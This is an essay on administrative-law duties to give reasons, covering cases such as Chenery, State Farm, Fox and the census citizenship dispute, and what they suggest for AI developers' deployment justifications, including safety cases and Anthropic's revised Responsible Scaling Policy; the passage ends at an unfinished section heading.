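# Duties to give reasons in administrative law, and what they suggest for justifying AI deployment decisions

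## What a duty to give reasons is, and what a deployment justification is

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement that a decision-maker state the grounds for a decision, so that the people affected and a court can examine those grounds. It is part of administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Courts in the United States and the European Union can strike down a government decision because its stated reasons are inadequate, even if the same decision would have survived with better reasons.

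Written reasons have lately become common in artificial intelligence too. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish or file long documents about a model's risks when they release it, and governments have begun to make written decisions about the models and the companies. Administrative lawyers have worked for most of a century on what makes written reasons more than a formality, though almost entirely for government decisions. Most of the law described below does not cover a company's own decision to release a model. A "deployment justification" is the company's written explanation of why releasing or using the model is acceptably safe.

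### The United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most American disputes over an agency's reasons. An agency that makes a general rule must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, and issue a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final version. Under 5 U.S.C. § 706, a reviewing court must "hold unlawful and set aside" any agency action it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful.

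Those words do not mention reasons, but judges read the requirement into them, and the resulting test is called arbitrary-and-capricious review. Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog, quotes the Supreme Court's current short form of the test: agency action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained", with a rational connection between the facts the agency found and the choice it made. In the demanding version, called hard-look review, the court checks that the agency examined the evidence, the alternatives and the objections. A 1983 case about car airbags supplied the four grounds on which agencies usually fail.

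The rule on which reasons count comes from a dispute that began before the Act. In 1937 Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company for utilities, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to approve a reorganisation. While successive plans were pending, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it approved a plan under which the managers had to surrender those shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while every other preferred shareholder could convert their shares into stock of the new company. Its stated reason was that courts had long forbidden trustees to deal in this way.

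In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that earlier court decisions did not support the rule the SEC had applied to company managers. The SEC's lawyers had also made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the SEC's long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the SEC's order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision. Lawyers call a justification first offered after the decision, usually in litigation, a post hoc reason.

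The U.S. Supreme Court (1943) explained its refusal on the ground that Congress had given the judgment about fair reorganisations to the SEC, and a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the SEC's decision for it. An appeal court, by contrast, can uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because judges are entitled to correct a lower court's legal reasoning. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. The 1943 opinion said that the Court was not asking for a particular form of explanation.

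The rest of the case is less encouraging about what a duty to give reasons can achieve. The SEC reconsidered the case under the standards in its own statute and in 1945 reached the same result. This time it explained at length how managers could influence the share price and the plan while buying, and why honest intentions did not remove the conflict of interest. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order. The Court restated the 1943 rule and said it followed that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that a court need not guess at it. Justice Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that neither the order nor the evidence nor the statute had changed, and wrote that judicial review had become "a hopeless formality for the litigant".

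Jackson's main complaint was that no rule had forbidden the purchases when the managers made them, which concerns retroactive law more than explanation. But he was right about the outcome, since the managers won in 1943 and still lost their profit. Their win got them a decision that the SEC had actually thought through on the grounds Congress had laid down, and that it then had to defend on those grounds. Whether that is worth four years of litigation depends on how often an agency that has to reconsider a decision finds that it cannot justify it.

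Courts still decide major cases on this rule. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a programme that protected from deportation some people who had come to the country illegally as children. Nine months later a new secretary gave further reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered only the original explanation and found it inadequate. According to SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice Roberts also stressed that judges should not substitute their judgment for the agency's.

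Agencies must also answer significant public comments, and a court can block a rule if they don't. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a single plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state borders, covering more than twenty states. Commenters raised the possibility that some states might drop out, which called into question whether the cost calculations would still hold for the rest. The EPA replied, in substance, that the parts of the plan were severable. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the challengers were likely to succeed because this was not a reasoned response, and it suspended the plan while litigation continued. The ruling drew sharp criticism. *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a commentary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, objects that the justices faulted the agency over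 "a single oblique reference" inside one comment. If that reading is fair, an agency can hardly know in advance which comments are significant, and its safest course is to answer everything at length.

The court and the challengers both work from the administrative record, which is the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Section 706 directs the court to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party". An agency therefore cannot defend its decision with a study commissioned after someone sues, and a challenger who wants evidence considered should normally submit it during the comment period.

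The challenger also needs standing, the legal right to bring the case. The Constitution limits federal courts to concrete disputes with consequences for the parties. Under the modern test, a challenger must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant's action caused and that a judgment could remedy. A company that a government decision shuts out of a market can easily meet this test. Someone who fears that a government has approved a dangerous AI model would probably struggle to meet it, because the feared harm is uncertain and falls on everybody.

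If the challenger wins, the court can send the decision back for better reasons (remand) and can also cancel it in the meantime (vacatur). The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, weighs how serious the defect is against how much disruption cancellation would cause. A rule remanded without vacatur stays in force while the agency rewrites its explanation, sometimes for years. Vacatur stops a project. Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) recounts how the same court vacated the approval of a railway line in Utah, until the Supreme Court reversed its ruling.

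Deference is the weight a court gives to the decision-maker's own judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court ended one kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is permissible. The Court left in place deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices. In May 2025, it unanimously reversed a lower court for showing too little deference to an agency's environmental review, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

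### The European Union and England

American judges had to infer the duty from the word "arbitrary", but the EU treaties state it explicitly. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires EU institutions to state the reasons for every legal act they adopt. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the same duty part of a right to good administration, which also includes the right to a hearing before an adverse decision and the right to see one's own file.

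Challengers enforce the duty through an annulment action under Article 263 TFEU, which they must normally bring within two months. The addressee of a decision can always sue. Anyone else generally has to show "direct and individual concern". Since the 1960s, the Court of Justice has read "individual" strictly, requiring that the act affect the challenger because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, much as it does an addressee. A narrower route exists for certain general acts that apply without further implementing measures. If the court annuls an act, the act is void and the institution must do what the judgment requires, which may mean deciding again.

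EU lawyers distinguish missing reasons from wrong reasons more sharply than American lawyers do. If the European Commission ordered an AI model off the market and gave only one sentence declaring the risk unacceptable, the developer could challenge the decision for missing reasons. This is a breach of an essential procedural requirement, and the judges may raise it even if the developer does not. If the Commission instead gave eighty pages of reasons that rested on a misread test result, the developer would have to plead and prove an error of substance. On complex technical questions, the judges look only for a manifest error of assessment, meaning a conclusion plainly untenable on the evidence. The Court of Justice set out the distinction in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), a dispute over French state aid. It had already held in *Michel v Parliament* (1981) that an institution cannot in principle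 cure missing reasons by revealing them once the case is in court, which is close to the American rule on post hoc reasons.

A developed legal system can operate without a general duty to give reasons, as England's does. In *Doody* (1993) the House of Lords required the Home Secretary to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had fixed their minimum terms, but Lord Mustill also said that there was no general duty to give reasons. The UK Supreme Court repeated the point in 2017 in a case about planning permission in Kent. Parliament imposes the duty by statute in many fields, and judges impose it where fairness requires it. Elsewhere, a claimant may have to argue from the outcome alone that no sensible official could have made the decision. Legislators and judges thus decide field by field whether to impose the duty, and they could decide either way for AI.

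### Safety cases, system cards and model reports

Three kinds of document can carry a deployment justification, and they differ in how much justifying the developer has to do.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model, usually on the day of release. It describes the model, outlines its training, reports tests for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour, and lists the safeguards around the product. Many cards also include a passage on why the developer judged the release acceptable, but a card without one would still be recognisable as a system card.

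"Model report" has a more exact meaning under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary 2025 code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI legislation. A developer that has signed the code submits the report to the Commission's AI Office when it brings one of the most capable models to market. The report describes the model and the work done to find and reduce its risks. It also gives the developer's reasons for proceeding: why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

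*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Its four parts are the objectives, which define "safe enough", the evidence, the arguments that connect the evidence to the objectives, and the scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. In the paper's example, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to do such harm even if it tried, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside experts who attacked the system. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools. If improvements exceed that allowance, the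 developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues require two features of a safety case that an administrative lawyer would recognise. First, the reader presumes the system unsafe until the argument succeeds, so the lack of an argument counts against the developer. Second, the developer must show both that it followed its own safety framework (the company-wide policy in which it sets capability thresholds and promises safeguards) and why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Safety cases came from industries such as petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited reliance on fixed design rules. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe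 they do.

### What makes reasons contestable

A document can be well structured and still not be open to challenge. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens to describe what else is needed. Somebody must give an account to a forum that can discuss it properly and impose consequences. They write about automated decisions about people, in areas such as credit and welfare, and do not claim that public-sector standards should bind private firms. But these requirements, combined with the court rules above, yield four conditions that apply just as well to a decision to release a model.

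Reasons have to be judged against a standard. The SEC had to decide whether a reorganisation was "fair and equitable", which is vague, but Congress had set that standard and the SEC could not change it. The one-in-ten-million figure is far more precise, but the precision is of little use if the developer chooses the figure and can change it after seeing the test results.

Critics need access to the evidence. A company can withhold it to protect its commercial interests, or bury it in so much material that critics can't find the part that matters. Cobbe and colleagues add "unwitting opacity", in which people never record the organisational side of a decision because it does not occur to them that anyone will need it. For a model release, the organisational side would include who objected internally and what answer they got, all of which a system card can omit even if it reports many test scores.

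A duty to give reasons requires that someone be entitled to object. In American rulemaking, any member of the public may comment, and those with standing may sue. The process Buhl and colleagues outline runs from the developer to a reviewer, who may be internal, and then to the decision-makers. It gives outsiders no right to be heard.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to impose a consequence when the reasons fail. A board of directors that reads a safety case can stop a release, but it is responsible for the company's revenue as well as the risk. Outside experts who find a flaw in a system card can publish it, but the developer may or may not change course. A court can cancel a decision, but the decision-maker may then make the same decision again with a better explanation, as the managers of Federal Water learned.

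## The car airbag rule: reversing a safety rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for American cars, withdrew a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1983, and that decision remains the leading authority on what an agency must explain when it reverses itself. Unlike the SEC, NHTSA ended up with a different rule after it lost.

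### Withdrawing the 1977 standard

NHTSA's original standard, from 1967, required only ordinary seatbelts, and too few people wore them. The agency then turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part, such as airbags that inflate in a crash and automatic belts that stay attached to the door and move into place by themselves. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), Justice White counted about sixty official notices in which the agency had imposed, changed, dropped and restored the requirement.

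The disputed version of the rule, issued in 1977, required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. It assumed that manufacturers would fit airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest.

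By 1981 the manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and owners would be able to detach most of those belts and leave them detached. In October 1981, with a new administration in office and the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA rescinded the requirement. It reasoned that using a detached automatic belt takes the same deliberate effort as using an ordinary one, so the agency could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use. The standard would cost around $1 billion, and the agency feared that an expensive rule with little benefit would turn the public against later safety measures. State Farm, a car insurer, and a trade association of insurers sued.

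### Airbags and belts in the Supreme Court

The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned analysis for abandoning a settled rule, whether it is tightening or loosening regulation, because the rule reflects the agency's earlier judgment about how to carry out the statute. It rejected the manufacturers' argument that courts should review the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a refusal to make one.

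White then set out four grounds on which a court will normally find a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

The silence on airbags fell under the second ground. NHTSA's finding about detachable belts justified stopping manufacturers from using them, but not giving up on airbags, which the agency still considered sound and effective. The obvious response was to require airbags alone, yet NHTSA's 1981 statement did not discuss that option. All nine justices found this arbitrary. In court, the manufacturers raised problems with an airbag-only rule, including small cars and public hostility, but the justices rejected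 these as post hoc reasons.

Under the Court's narrow holding, an agency need not examine every alternative anyone can imagine. NHTSA had to examine an airbag rule because airbags were already one of the two ways to comply with the existing standard, and the agency itself had judged them effective and worth the cost. It could have suspended the standard while it studied such a rule.

The Court split five to four on the detachable belts. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbit drivers had found 34 per cent usage with manual belts and 84 per cent with automatic ones, and surveys of Chevrolet Chevette drivers had found a similar gap. NHTSA discounted these figures because the buyers were unusual and because many of the cars would not start with the belt unfastened. The majority left that judgment to the agency but held that it had ignored a difference between the two kinds of belt. A driver must fasten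 a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists wore belts some of the time, and if they forgot about an automatic belt, it would stay fastened. NHTSA was free to doubt this effect, but it had to discuss it and could not simply cite "substantial uncertainty".

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation adequate, "while by no means a model". The agency had expected a small increase in belt use and judged it not worth the money. He agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it dropped airbags and non-detachable belts. But he said the change seemed related to the election of a president from another party, and he called an election "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reweigh costs and benefits.

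Rehnquist's argument about detachable belts is stronger than the majority's. The majority accepted NHTSA's view of the only field evidence but faulted the agency for not discussing an inference about forgetful drivers that rested largely on attitude surveys. His point about elections is also compatible with the unanimous part of the decision, because even if new officials care more about cost than their predecessors did, that does not explain why they never mentioned airbags.

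In July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a new rule that restored the requirement for passive restraints. She considered an airbag-only requirement this time but rejected it, citing cost and doubtful public acceptance. A later U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a four-year phase-in from September 1986. Under the rule, the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws that met federal criteria. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met the criteria, and the requirement took full effect for the 1990 model year, six years later than the 1977 plan. Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 transport law, which covered all new cars by the 1998 model year.

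The insurers therefore gained more from winning than the managers of Federal Water did. The judgment forced the agency to consider an option it had skipped, and although this did not produce an airbag rule, the agency found that it could not justify having no passive-restraint rule at all.

### When a reversal needs a fuller explanation

After 1983, lower courts disagreed about whether a reversal needs stronger reasons than a fresh decision. The Supreme Court settled the question in a case about swearing on television. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had tolerated isolated expletives. In 2004 it decided that a single expletive could be indecent, and later applied that view to two awards shows on the Fox network. An appeals court demanded a more substantial explanation for the change.

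In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that demand. An agency that changes policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so. The statute must permit the new policy, and the agency must have good reasons for it and believe it is better. The agency need not convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that an agency should have to explain why it changed its mind, not just why the new policy is sensible.

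The majority partly accommodated Breyer's concern. In the passage reproduced in Ballotpedia's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, the majority says an agency owes a more detailed justification when, for example, its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. An agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores either the contradictory findings or the reliance.

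*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) concerned a policy that businesses had relied on. Since 1978 the Department of Labor had accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisors, the employees who sell repair work to customers, and dealers had built their pay arrangements around that position. In 2011 the department reversed it and barely explained why. The Supreme Court held that, given the dealers' reliance, so brief an explanation could not support the change. It therefore refused to give the department's reading of the statute the deference that agencies then received. Two years later the Court interpreted the statute itself and sided with the dealers.

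The 2020 *Regents* decision, on the programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation, combined the airbag point with the reliance point. The programme postponed deportation and made people eligible for work permits and other benefits. The Attorney General had concluded that it was unlawful, but his legal objection concerned the benefits. The Department of Homeland Security ended both parts without considering whether to keep only the protection from deportation. It also did not consider the roughly 700,000 people who had enrolled in degrees, taken jobs and bought homes while the programme protected them. The government argued that the programme had always been temporary and had conferred no rights. Chief Justice Roberts replied that this might well make the reliance weaker, but that the department had to weigh it before ending the programme. The department discussed reliance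 in a later memorandum, which came too late for the Court to consider.

An agency can escape these duties if it never took a firm position. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes who needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that its guidance had suggested they could do without long-term studies, and that it then rejected their applications for lack of robust evidence that their products helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. A federal appeals court called this a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), because the guidance was ambiguous and full of caveats and the denials were consistent enough with it.

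Some of the companies had also expected the FDA to tolerate their type of device. The Court said that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025). The FDA had told applicants that their marketing plans mattered and then had not read them. The justices sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether this error made any difference.

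This result is reasonable for an agency that was still working out what evidence it needed. It also encourages agencies to hedge, because an agency must explain any departure from a clear commitment but may not have to explain a departure from a heavily qualified one.

### The 2026 repeal of the endangerment finding

EPA is now defending a much larger reversal. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new motor vehicles contribute to the danger. That finding was the legal basis for vehicle emission standards under three administrations. On 12 February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and, with it, all federal greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles.

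EPA's main reason is legal. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency argues that the Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. It cites recent rulings in which the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean.

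EPA also argues that the standards are futile. *Trump EPA Has Mounted Some Truly Elegant Arguments For Repeal*, a sympathetic commentary by Wojick, quotes the agency's statement that eliminating all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would have "no material impact on global climate indicators through 2100". *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), from Watts Up With That?, which also supports the repeal, puts the avoided warming at 0.007 °C and sea-level rise at 0.7 centimetres.

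Opponents dispute both reasons. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who worked on climate policy in the Obama White House, called the legal arguments a "rehash" of those that lost in 2007 (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). Three of the four justices who dissented then are still on the Court, and all five in the majority have left. In April, sixteen health and environmental groups petitioned EPA to reconsider, arguing that the futility claims were wrong and unsupported.

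How much explanation EPA owes depends on which of its two reasons decides the case. If the Act gives EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, the agency made no policy choice that it needs to explain, and judges will settle that question without deferring to its reading. If they reject that reading, the repeal depends on EPA's claim that regulation is futile, which the *Fox* decision makes harder to defend. In 2009 the agency found that vehicle emissions contribute to a dangerous problem. A conclusion that removing all of them would make no material difference is at least in tension with that finding, so EPA would need to explain in detail what changed in the evidence or in its view of what counts as a contribution. It would also have to address the effect on companies and states that planned around the standards for more than a decade.

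A ruling is some way off. Seventeen groups filed the first petition in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, and 24 states and a number of cities and counties followed in March. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reports that in April the court set deadlines only for preliminary motions and declined to schedule the main briefs until it had resolved them. One of those motions asks the court to suspend the repeal. According to Watts Up With That?, the court had still not decided the motions or scheduled the main briefs in mid-August. Menton, who favours the repeal, suspects the court is stalling until a new president can reverse the policy again. But delay does not obviously help the challengers, because the repeal stays in force unless the court suspends it. A lawyer on their side also predicted at the outset that the case would take a few years.

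### Loosening a published safety commitment

AI developers also publish and revise safety rules, although the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to a private company's policies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

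Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It presents the strongest future safeguards, such as security against well-resourced attackers who try to steal a model, as recommendations for the whole industry that the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The company kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

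If the *Fox* rule applied, Anthropic would first have to acknowledge the change. It did so, and even critics credit it for that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable, but he prefers that it break with them openly rather than silently.

Anthropic acknowledged its change to a smaller promise less fully. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the 2023 policy as committing the company to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Anthropic activated the third level in May 2025. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left the higher levels largely undefined and had "hoped" to develop them later. A court would want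 the company to describe the old commitment accurately before explaining why it abandoned that commitment.

The next requirement is good reasons, and Anthropic offers several. Its main one is that if a cautious developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. It adds that politicians have turned against regulation and that a single company may be unable to meet the highest safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below the thresholds, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to stop. Williams and Freund reply that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the company will largely be assessing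 its own work. These criticisms are serious, but they would not defeat the policy under *Fox*, which does not require the new policy to be better than the old one.

Anthropic would have to say more about the facts. The old policy assumed that tests would show when a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic gives a specific account of why that assumption failed. It reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but a long laboratory trial has not shown that the risk is high. Anthropic gives less support for its argument about competitors. A regulator may act on a prediction, but it has to show the basis for it. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and Karnofsky writes that some companies would treat a pause as an opportunity but declines to name them.

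The airbag decision also raises the question of whether Anthropic considered narrower alternatives. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and used this escape clause when it needed to. Karnofsky rejects this option because the company would have had two incompatible plans, and because he doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anyone. His answer is reasonable, but he gives it in a personal post, which he opens by saying that the views are not Anthropic's. Anthropic's announcement does not discuss the option. An agency that explained its rejection of an alternative only in an employee's blog would risk losing in court on the same ground as NHTSA.

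The explanation is weakest on reliance. Other developers modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company could answer, as the FDA did, that its text was full of caveats, since the policy had an escape clause and the company had always called it a living document. That might persuade a court that the reliance deserved little weight. But under *Regents* Anthropic would have to weigh the reliance in the decision itself, and the announcement does not mention the people who had believed the promise.

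## The census citizenship question: which documents a court may see

In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. Fifteen months later the Supreme Court sent the decision back to his department because it did not believe the reason he had given. NHTSA had lost the airbag case because its published explanation left out an option. Five justices found Ross's published explanation adequate, but he lost because of internal papers that the government had left out of its first filing.

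### The memo and the first record

The census count determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and the government uses it to distribute federal money. Almost every census from 1820 to 2000 asked at least some people about citizenship or place of birth. But the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had long resisted asking everyone again because it expected some non-citizens to stop responding.

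According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the one reason Ross gave in his decision memo was that the Department of Justice had requested the data. The department wanted citizenship figures for each census block, the basic unit for drawing electoral districts, to better enforce the Voting Rights Act's ban on diluting minority votes. The Bureau recommended using records held by other agencies. Ross replied that those records were missing for more than 10 per cent of the population, and chose to combine them with a question on the census form. He acknowledged that the question might lower the response rate but found the evidence inconclusive.

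Eighteen states sued, along with cities, counties and organisations that work with immigrants. In June 2018 the government filed its administrative record, which included the Justice Department's request and the Bureau's analyses. Judging by those papers, the Commerce Secretary had received the request, consulted his experts and disagreed with them on a debatable point.

Shortly afterwards, at the Justice Department's urging, the government added a new memo from Ross to provide "further background and context". The memo disclosed that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would support and request one. His inquiry therefore prompted the department's later formal request, which had supposedly led him to consider the question.

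### Completing the record and questioning the Secretary

The challengers asked the trial judge to make the government complete the record by handing over papers that the department had considered but not filed. They also asked for extra-record discovery, which produces evidence from outside the record, such as officials' testimony under oath. The judge granted both requests at the same hearing, although the law makes extra-record discovery much harder to get.

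The law on what evidence a court may consider when reviewing an agency's decision comes largely from a dispute over a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Congress had barred federal money for roads through public parks unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. In 1969 the Transportation Secretary approved the highway, which would destroy 26 acres of the park, without explaining why no other route would do. The government defended him with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected those statements as post hoc reasons and told the trial court to review the decision on the full administrative record instead. If that record did not reveal the Secretary's reasons, the trial court could require the officials involved to testify.

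Courts allow such testimony only rarely. In a dispute over the fees that agents charged at livestock markets, a trial court had heard the Secretary of Agriculture testify about how he reached his decision. The Supreme Court said in 1938 that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had held the hearing the law required. The usual authority for this rule is *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a later decision in the same dispute. Under *Overton Park*, a challenger may still question officials of an agency that explained its decision at the time, but only after making "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

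Ross had given an explanation for his decision, so the challengers needed to make that showing. The government did not dispute that its record was incomplete, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. But it objected to the discovery, especially the judge's order that Ross and the acting head of the Justice Department's civil rights division give depositions, which are sworn answers to the other side's lawyers before trial. The Supreme Court halted Ross's deposition but allowed the other, and the case ended without Ross's testimony.

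The justices later held that the judge had ordered discovery too early, because at that stage the challengers were entitled only to the complete record. But the pages added to the record largely justified the discovery that followed, so the Court considered all of the evidence. The lesson for challengers is to get the documents first and then use them to argue for testimony.

### A reasonable choice with a contrived reason

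Chief Justice Roberts wrote for two different majorities and was the only justice in both. He and four conservative colleagues held that the evidence supported Ross's choice. Under the Bureau's plan, statisticians would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census also asked the question. The Bureau could not measure which method's errors were worse. It predicted that responses from non-citizen households would fall by 5.1 per cent, but the surveys it used differed in other ways that might have discouraged people from responding. Roberts concluded that Congress had given such choices to the Secretary, and that judges could not override him just because they found the Bureau more persuasive.

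Justice Breyer and the three other liberal justices disagreed. Breyer pointed to the Bureau's estimate that 630,000 more households would not respond, and to evidence that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate.

The four liberal justices joined Roberts in finding that Ross's stated reason was not the real one. The evidence showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the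 division's letter, and the Justice Department then declined to meet the Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts accepted that a minister may take office with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He also accepted that a court cannot reject a stated reason merely because the agency had unstated ones, such as politics. But Ross's only stated reason was enforcing voting rights, and Roberts wrote that it "seems to have been contrived". Lawyers call such a false reason a pretext. Roberts wrote that the duty to explain exists so that courts and the public can scrutinise genuine reasons, and that accepting invented ones would defeat its purpose.

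The Court returned the decision to the department without holding that a citizenship question was unlawful. Ross could have tried again with his real reason, and the first majority's reasoning suggests that he might have won, but he had almost no time. The government had repeatedly told the justices that it had to finalise the questionnaire by the end of June, as SCOTUSblog reported, and the ruling came on 27 June. The administration gave up on the question in July, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought had probably made the remaining challenges moot. The SEC took two years over its second attempt in the Federal Water case, but here the printing deadline meant that the remand ended the government's effort to add the question.

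Justice Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. Courts normally presume that officials act properly. He read the documents as showing at most that Ross had several reasons, and noted that six Justice Department lawyers had written or reviewed the letter. He argued that nearly every major decision involves political pressure, reluctant staff and contacts between departments, so opponents can always assemble a story about hidden motives. He thought a court could have struck down the 2015 rules on equal treatment of internet traffic in the same way, since critics said the regulator had adopted them because President Obama told it to. Even failed challenges, he warned, would burden officials with depositions and delay.

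Thomas is right that the doctrine is open to abuse, and Roberts found no single step in the process improper. But in Thomas's example, critics alleged that the regulator had an additional political motive, and the majority's rule permits such a motive. The rule's more serious weakness is that agencies can easily avoid it. Because Roberts relied on Ross having stated only one reason, a careful department will state several and make sure that at least one is true. Thomas also predicted that challengers would make the argument again, and they have. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* recounts one example, in which a judge found signs of pretext when she temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

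### When internal papers never reach the court

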